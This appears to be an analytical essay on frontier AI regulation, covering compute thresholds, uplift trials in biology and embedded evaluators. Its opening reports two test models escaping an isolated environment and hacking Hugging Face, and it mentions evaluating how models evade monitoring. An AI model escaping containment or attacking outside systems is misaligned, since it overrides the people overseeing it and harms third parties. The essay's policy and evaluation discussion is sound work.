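In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53, a California law, and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. The company was large enough for the law to cover it, but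 the relevant rules did not apply to this activity. Deciding which developers a law covers is therefore separate from deciding what they must do.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. A newer Californian bill, SB 27, comes closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would set a company-wide limit on the share of computing power used for research, and a waiting period for each newly changed model before the company could use it in its own research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

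### Models below the threshold

Thresholds based on computing power have advantages. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that, for a given type of model, training compute is strongly correlated with capability. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

A statement by Anthropic's chief science officer suggests that the correlation is now too loose for a fixed threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes training after the initial stage, according to a clarification on Twitter reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts such training, so Kaplan's figure is comparable with its threshold.

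A Claude model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is, so Anthropic could release it without the report the law requires for frontier models. The company would still have its other duties if it had trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. The word "most" suggests that it has, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Mythos and Fable, the most capable Claude models, exceeded the threshold. The company-level duties therefore partly make up for the weakness in the model threshold. A company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations would escape the law completely, whatever its revenue.

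Ball and Ramakrishnan expected almost the opposite problem, that the law would cover too many models. They wrote in 2025 that the most powerful models of the next few years would probably exceed any threshold drawn at the time. Kaplan's statement shows that a threshold can also fail to cover frontier models, which counts against their forecast but strengthens their first premise.

The gap will grow if training methods keep improving. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today (California's threshold) would take about 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) in two years. The Commission can lower its threshold in response, but in California a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature each year.

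Other measurements of a model's training have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so it misses what that later stage adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports figures from Kaplan's article in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The two companies measure loss on different text, so comparisons within each company are safer than comparisons between them.

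Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, which could create other safety problems. Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and of how much of the development work AI does, which describes the company rather than a model.

A capability test would follow the risk more closely, but a developer cannot know the result before training. That is a drawback in California, where the law's criteria for revising its definitions favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply early and that outsiders can verify (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). No obvious trigger does well on all three criteria.

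| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it follow capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, from the plan | With difficulty: Kaplan says public estimates for Claude were usually too high | Less closely as methods improve |
| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Revenue fairly easily, research spending less so | Only loosely |
| Measured capability | No | Only with access to the model | Most closely, if the testers bring out the model's best performance |

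### A person with a model

Developers also set their own thresholds in published safety frameworks, which specify in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of an ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The wording refers to a model, but whether the model has reached the threshold depends on what a person can do with it.

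A high score on a biology exam does not answer that question. The model may know only what the person could find online anyway. It may also give correct instructions that a beginner cannot carry out, because laboratory work needs practice. Evaluators therefore estimate what they call uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

The result depends on the person as well as the model. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a difficult procedure from 1% to 5% and a trained biologist's from 30% to 45%. The beginner becomes five times as likely to succeed, but the biologist gains more percentage points. A threshold written for people with basic training doesn't cover the biologist's gain, which could matter more if the people most likely to attempt an attack are trained biologists.

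*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory, using tasks that together represented a virology workflow. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. The main outcome was completion of the core set of tasks, which 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group achieved. The difference was not statistically significant.

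The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 percentage points, which includes a near-doubling of the success rate. A trial would need about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%.

Results on the separate tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. The group that used them did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of its members managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The results suggest that the models may have helped people with individual steps but not helped many of them complete the whole workflow, as the bottleneck formula predicts.

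The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It provides little evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and no direct evidence about trained biologists or groups of people. A developer who cited it as evidence that a model released in late 2026 was safe would have to argue that the improvements since mid-2025 do not matter in the laboratory. Such trials take months, so the models tested will often be out of date when the results appear. Tests of the model alone are faster, and repeating the trial could show how well those tests predict what people can do with a model's help.

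### Checks inside companies

A model's developer also affects whether it is dangerous in practice, by deciding who may use it, what safeguards it has and how closely staff watch it. In late 2026, several companies agreed to let outsiders examine these decisions.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

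Embedded evaluators can examine unreleased models and how staff use them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things for outside evaluators to monitor: how much of the research AI carries out, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Questioning a model cannot reveal any of these. For example, two companies could run identical agents, but a person might review every risky action at one company while no one reviews them at the other.

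Redactions limit this kind of check, as they did in METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. Under the agreement, METR could still say whether its findings depended on what Anthropic had removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The White House has obtained broader but less specific commitments, which are voluntary. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

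| Check | What it can examine that a model test cannot | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | How staff use and oversee unreleased models | Anthropic can redact their reports |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Internal safety practices within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact reports and ask for delays |
| Internal safety team | Plans and decisions before they are final | Managers may be able to overrule it |
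| Outside auditor | Whether the company followed its own rules | The standards are not yet settled |

Suppose a company's policy forbids releasing any model that fails a biology test until extra safeguards are in place. The test shows whether the model needs those safeguards. An internal safety team can object before the release, but the effect of its objection depends on whether it can stop the release, as with the AI agents whose colleagues ignored their objections. An auditor can later compare the dates of the test, the safeguards and the release, and find out who approved the release.

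Passing an audit does not show that a company's model is safe, because the company can follow a weak policy perfectly. If the biology test is too easy, the auditor will find that everyone acted correctly, and only a better test of the model, or of people using it, will reveal the danger. But no test of OpenAI's released products would have revealed that its isolated environment could fail, as it did in July, so someone had to examine the environment itself.
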